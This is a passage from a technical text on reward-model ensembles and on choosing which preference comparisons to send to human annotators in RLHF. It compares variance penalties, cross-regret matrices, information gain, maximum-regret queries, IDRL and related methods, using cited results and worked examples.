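More recent results also cast doubt on the variance penalty. Banerjee and colleagues used a 20-member ensemble to train two policies with PPO, and estimated the probability that training makes the policy worse. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the loosest limit on how far training could move it, this probability was 64% with the plain reward and 62% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$.

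Their own method reduced the proportion of policies that got worse to 5%. It centres the rewards for each prompt and then divides each one by its variance, so uncertain rewards have less influence, whether high or low. The improvement was smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, from 38% to 25%. These figures don't measure how much a successful policy improves, and the ground truth is again a learned reward model.

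Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Using the judges' mean score led to a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum score and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of the methods differed from the mean by a statistically clear margin. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because it had so few problems and the small model that wrote the answers solved just 3% of them per attempt.

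### Comparing the members' policies

A developer can optimise a policy against each member and calculate the cross-regret matrix instead of measuring the variance on each response. For each policy, the other members stand in for the ground truth.

The matrix contains information about direction that the variance lacks. Changing R3's score for d from 4 to −4 leaves the variance between R1 and R3 the same but reduces the loss under R1 from 3 to zero.

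The matrix also depends on how strongly the developer plans to optimise. For R1 and R3, the average variance on the reference policy's responses is 0.04 regardless of how the developer uses the scores, but the loss from selecting with R3 is about seven times as large for best-of-100 as for best-of-10.

For best-of-n, the matrix takes almost no extra computation. With five members and 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a developer needs 320,000 scores to calculate the variances. The developer can use the same scores to find which response each member would choose and how the others rate it, for every n up to 64. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of the models' choices is a matrix of this kind, averaged over pairs of models. Much larger samples require a lot of computation, though. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000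 prompts.

For PPO, the matrix requires a separate training run for each member. A compromise that needs less compute is to train one policy and track the variance of the members' rewards on its responses. Coste and colleagues did this with clean labels and found that the variance nearly tripled when they optimised the mean reward. With noisy labels, it grew by about 150% when they optimised the mean, but only 20% when they also penalised variance. The smaller increase shows that the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagree, but the policy could still have moved towards errors they share.

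Variance applies to individual responses, so an optimiser can use it during training and a developer can use it to choose which responses to send to annotators. The matrix, by contrast, has only one number for each pair of members, so someone has to look at the policies' responses to find out what caused a large loss.

If all the members share an error, the matrix will show little or no loss, because each member gives the others' policies high scores. A person can still find the error by reading the trained policies' outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and overlong summaries by examining outputs by hand and comparing them with the human preference data, although the members' scores did not reveal them.

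## Which disagreements are worth a human label?

Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer improving a reward model must choose which pairs of responses to show annotators. The usual approach is to choose pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. This requires a measure of disagreement, which we can test by training on labels for the pairs it selects and checking how good the resulting policy is.

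### Asking where predictions differ

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, they drew ten times as many as they needed, predicted the preferred clip with each reward model in an ensemble of three, and kept the pairs with the highest variance in those predictions.

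Because this rule compares predicted preferences rather than scores, it ignores constant offsets such as the one between R1 and R2. R1 and R3 make different predictions only for pairs that include d, the worst response, which R3 ranks first. The variance is highest for b and d, where R1 gives d a 12% chance of winning and R3 gives it 88%. This rule would expose R3's mistake, but only if d is among the candidates. A set of ten random pairs from the reference policy has just an 18% chance of including d.

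Christiano and colleagues got mixed results when they compared this rule with random queries, and on some tasks choosing by variance made performance worse. They call the rule a crude approximation and say the ideal would be to choose queries by the expected value of the information they provide.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, choose the query whose answer should reveal most about the reward function. Let $p_r$ be the probability of the annotator preferring the first option if $r$ is the true reward, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information gain is

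$$I = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_r[p_r]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[H(p_r)\bigr]$$

The first term is large when the developer can't predict the answer. The second is small when each plausible reward makes a confident prediction. If two responses are equally good under every plausible reward, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero and the rule doesn't select that pair for labeling.

### Labels that can't change the policy

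Both rules can lead a developer to collect labels on differences that don't affect behaviour. Suppose the developer knows that responses b and c score 2 and 3, and that a and d score 1 and −2, but doesn't know which response in each pair scores higher. All four possible score assignments are equally likely, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Value of one comparison | a and d | b and c |
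|---|---|---|
| Variance of predicted preferences | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Information gain about the reward | 0.72 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Fall in expected regret, exact optimisation | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gain under KL regularisation, β = 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.09 |
| Gain under KL regularisation, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Asking the annotator about b and c lowers the expected regret from 0.5 to 0.27. Asking about a and d can't lower it, because an exact optimiser never chooses either. Variance and information gain both still rank a and d higher, because the larger gap makes the annotator's answer more reliable.

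The last two rows show the average rise in expected score minus the KL penalty, with the usual reference probabilities. With $\beta = 0.25$, the label on b and c is again worth far more. With $\beta = 1$, the label on a and d is worth twice as much as the label on b and c, because a has a probability of 50% in the reference policy and is still fairly likely in the optimised policy. If the annotator prefers a to d, a's probability in the optimised policy rises from 5% to 16%. Which disagreement is more worth labelling therefore depends on how strongly the developer will optimise.

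### Comparing the best behaviour under two rewards

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, build queries from optimal behaviour. They assume a user judges a robot's path by a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Each query takes three steps.

1. Sample many plausible sets of weights and find the best path for each.
2. For every two sets of weights, calculate how badly each one's best path does under the other, and add the two regrets.
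3. Multiply the total by the probability of both sets of weights given the answers so far, and show the user the two paths with the highest result.

In the example above, this rule can only select b and c for a human label. Given R1 and R3, it would select c and d, whether or not a random sample includes d. Given R1 and R4, there would be no regret, since c is best under both.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain about the weights in 200 runs, each with a simulated user answering ten queries. In a driving task with four features, the two rules led to about equally good behaviour, although information gain produced more accurate weights. With more features, the regret rule brought the average loss close to zero by the eighth query, while information gain still had a median loss of about 5% after ten.

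The difference was larger for a mobile robot crossing a site with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. Nearly every run with the regret rule found the best path after five queries, while the average loss with information gain was still about 15% after eight queries. The two rules estimated the weights equally badly, so measuring the error in the weights would not have shown this difference.

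The regret rule's queries were also easier to answer. In the first driving task, the simulated user picked the better path with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% under information gain. Simulated users make fewer mistakes when one path is better by a wider margin, and the rule tends to select such pairs. Real users may find some of those comparisons harder.

The main difficulty is finding the best behaviour for every plausible reward. For a language model, a developer could use best-of-n instead, sampling 100 responses, picking the one each reward model scores highest, and asking an annotator to compare the two. With R1 and R3, the annotator would compare c with d about 63% of the time, whereas only 2% of random pairs include d. The rest of the time, both models would almost always score c highest, so the developer could skip the label.

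### Asking about the difference in return

Two good policies often have much in common, and labels on the common part don't help choose between them. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects food but doesn't know what its user likes. Two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Learning the whole reward function takes four ratings, while choosing a route takes only two, for the apple and the corn.

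The paper's method, IDRL, keeps a set of candidate policies, each optimised for a reward function drawn from current beliefs. It uses the linearity of expected return. If the reward depends only on the state, the difference between two policies is

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) = \sum_s \bigl(\eta^{\pi_1}(s) - \eta^{\pi_2}(s)\bigr)\,R(s)$$

so a state that both policies visit equally often cancels, as the cherry does. IDRL first finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then chooses the query that should reveal most about that difference. When beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, this means picking the two policies with the largest variance in the difference, and then the query that leaves the least variance.

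The researchers rejected the more obvious aim of learning as much as possible about which policy is optimal, because tracking beliefs over all policies is intractable and distinguishing between two policies with nearly the same return has little value.

The IDRL experiments used two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The queries were requests to rate short clips, and the table shows the regret of a policy trained after 20 queries.

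| Query rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries over the whole corridor. IDRL initially queried clips near the start, where the early policies stayed, and then queried later ones farther along as the policies improved. Its policies were better, but its reward model wasn't always more accurate overall.

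IDRL with 20 updates took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other rules, so it makes sense only when labels cost more than computation. Its results were also less consistent on eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, where it learned faster on average but did worse than random queries on a few.

### Putting any measure into the query rule

Maximum regret and IDRL both aim at one good policy. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer choose any measure $f$ of how well two reward functions agree, such as minus their EPIC distance. The aim is a learned reward that agrees with the true one. Because nobody knows the true reward, they replace it with a second draw from current beliefs. After $K$ answers, collected in a dataset $\mathcal{D}_K$, the objective is

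$$\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathcal{D}_K)}\bigl[f(R_w, R_{w'})\bigr]$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws of the reward's parameters. Planning all the queries together is intractable, so Ellis and colleagues choose the query that gives the highest expected agreement after one answer. Calculating this directly would require new samples for every possible answer to every candidate query. With Bayes' rule, they reduce it to

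$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\bigl[p_w(q)\,p_{w'}(q)\,f(R_w,R_{w'})\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[p_w(q)\bigr]}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $q$ to query $Q$, and $p_w(q)$ is the probability of answer $q$ if the true reward has parameters $w$. All the expectations use beliefs from before the query, so one set of samples is enough for every candidate query. In the term for each answer, a pair of rewards has a large weight if both make that answer likely.

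Changing $f$ can change which query is better. In the example with two uncertain pairs, two draws from the developer's beliefs have an average regret of 0.5 under exact optimisation. Asking about b and c lowers this to 0.39, and asking about a and d doesn't change it. If $f$ is instead minus the EPIC distance with uniform coverage, the average distance is 0.34. Asking about b and c lowers it only to 0.33, while asking about a and d lowers it to 0.14.

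Ellis and colleagues tried three measures:

- Answer likelihood is high if each reward gives a high probability to the choices that the other would make on a set of comparisons.
- EPIC distance, with its sign reversed, compares the rewards after removing shaping and scale.
- A trajectory-ranking measure turns each reward into probabilities over a set of trajectories, in proportion to the exponential of their total reward, and takes the distance between the two lists of probabilities.

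The last of these measures depends on more than ranking. R1 and R4 rank the four responses identically, but the distance between them is 0.44 because R4 puts nearly all the probability on c. The probabilities are those of a Boltzmann policy, so this measure comes closer to comparing the induced policies.

They tested the rule in three domains, each time asking questions about one setting and measuring agreement in another. The first domain was synthetic, with 15 features whose distribution changed between settings. In the second, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different model of arm. The third used Reddit comments, with questions about a veterinary advice forum and a test on a philosophy forum. Its reward was a weighted sum of features such as readability, sentiment and relevance.

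The new rules beat information gain in all three domains, by up to 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. They tested EPIC only on the robot arm, because the other two domains lack the separate transitions it requires. On the Reddit comments, the rule based on answer likelihood eventually outperformed the ranking rule even on the ranking measure. Choosing queries one at a time may explain this.

These results are weak evidence about trained policies. All the answers were simulated, and the experiments measured agreement between rewards rather than the return of a policy. They compared the method only with information gain, not with maximum regret or IDRL. The Reddit test also used a small set of hand-chosen features, which is very different from training a neural reward model for a chatbot.

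Like ensemble variance, all these rules can miss an error shared by every plausible reward. If every plausible reward overrates d by the same amount as R3, no query about d looks useful, but random queries would sometimes include it.

### Queries far from the current policy

Many methods store and reuse old behaviour to save labels and computation, and they choose queries from everything stored. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensemble disagreement often selects behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Labels on that behaviour may improve the reward model overall but do little for the policy's next update.

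To fix this, they choose queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Making only this change to PEBBLE, a widely used method, clearly improved performance on three simulated movement tasks. Their full method also changes how the policy reuses old experience and how the reward model learns from each label. With 100 labels, it gave a simulated walker an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE with disagreement queries and 949 for training on the true reward. Taking 20% or 50% of the queries from all stored trajectories made the full method worse.

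This can't explain the mixed results that Christiano and colleagues got from choosing queries by variance, since their training already drew queries from current behaviour. Another of their tests supports the need for recent queries. When they collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

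Hu and colleagues also give a bound. If the reward model's average absolute error on the policy's own behaviour is at most $\varepsilon$, the average error in the policy's estimated values is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, plus any error from estimating those values. The proof assumes that the policy's mix of states and actions stays the same from step to step, and the bound covers only the current policy. Recent queries can't show whether some untried behaviour would be better, so the training algorithm has to explore by itself. When Hu and colleagues removed the exploration component from their algorithm, performance got worse.

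### Labels for the next task

Labels chosen to find one task's best policy may leave the reward wrong for another task. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this and suggests choosing queries for a distribution of environments.

Wilde and colleagues tested how well the loss in one scenario predicts the loss in others. In the first driving task, they moved the other car and found a correlation of 0.92 between the loss in the original scenario and the loss in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. They generated the weights for this test at random, so it shows that low regret can carry over, but not that labels chosen by regret are the best ones for a new scenario. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted the loss on new routes, because each weight concerns one area and a route may cross areas that earlier queries never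 covered.

The developer can apply Ellis and colleagues' rule directly to the new setting, but has to know what that setting will be. In the example with two uncertain pairs, suppose b and c might become unavailable. If they did, the developer would have to choose between a and d, with an expected regret of 1.5. One label on that pair would have lowered the expected regret to 0.14. Under exact optimisation, the label on a and d is the better choice if the chance of losing b and c is above about 15%.
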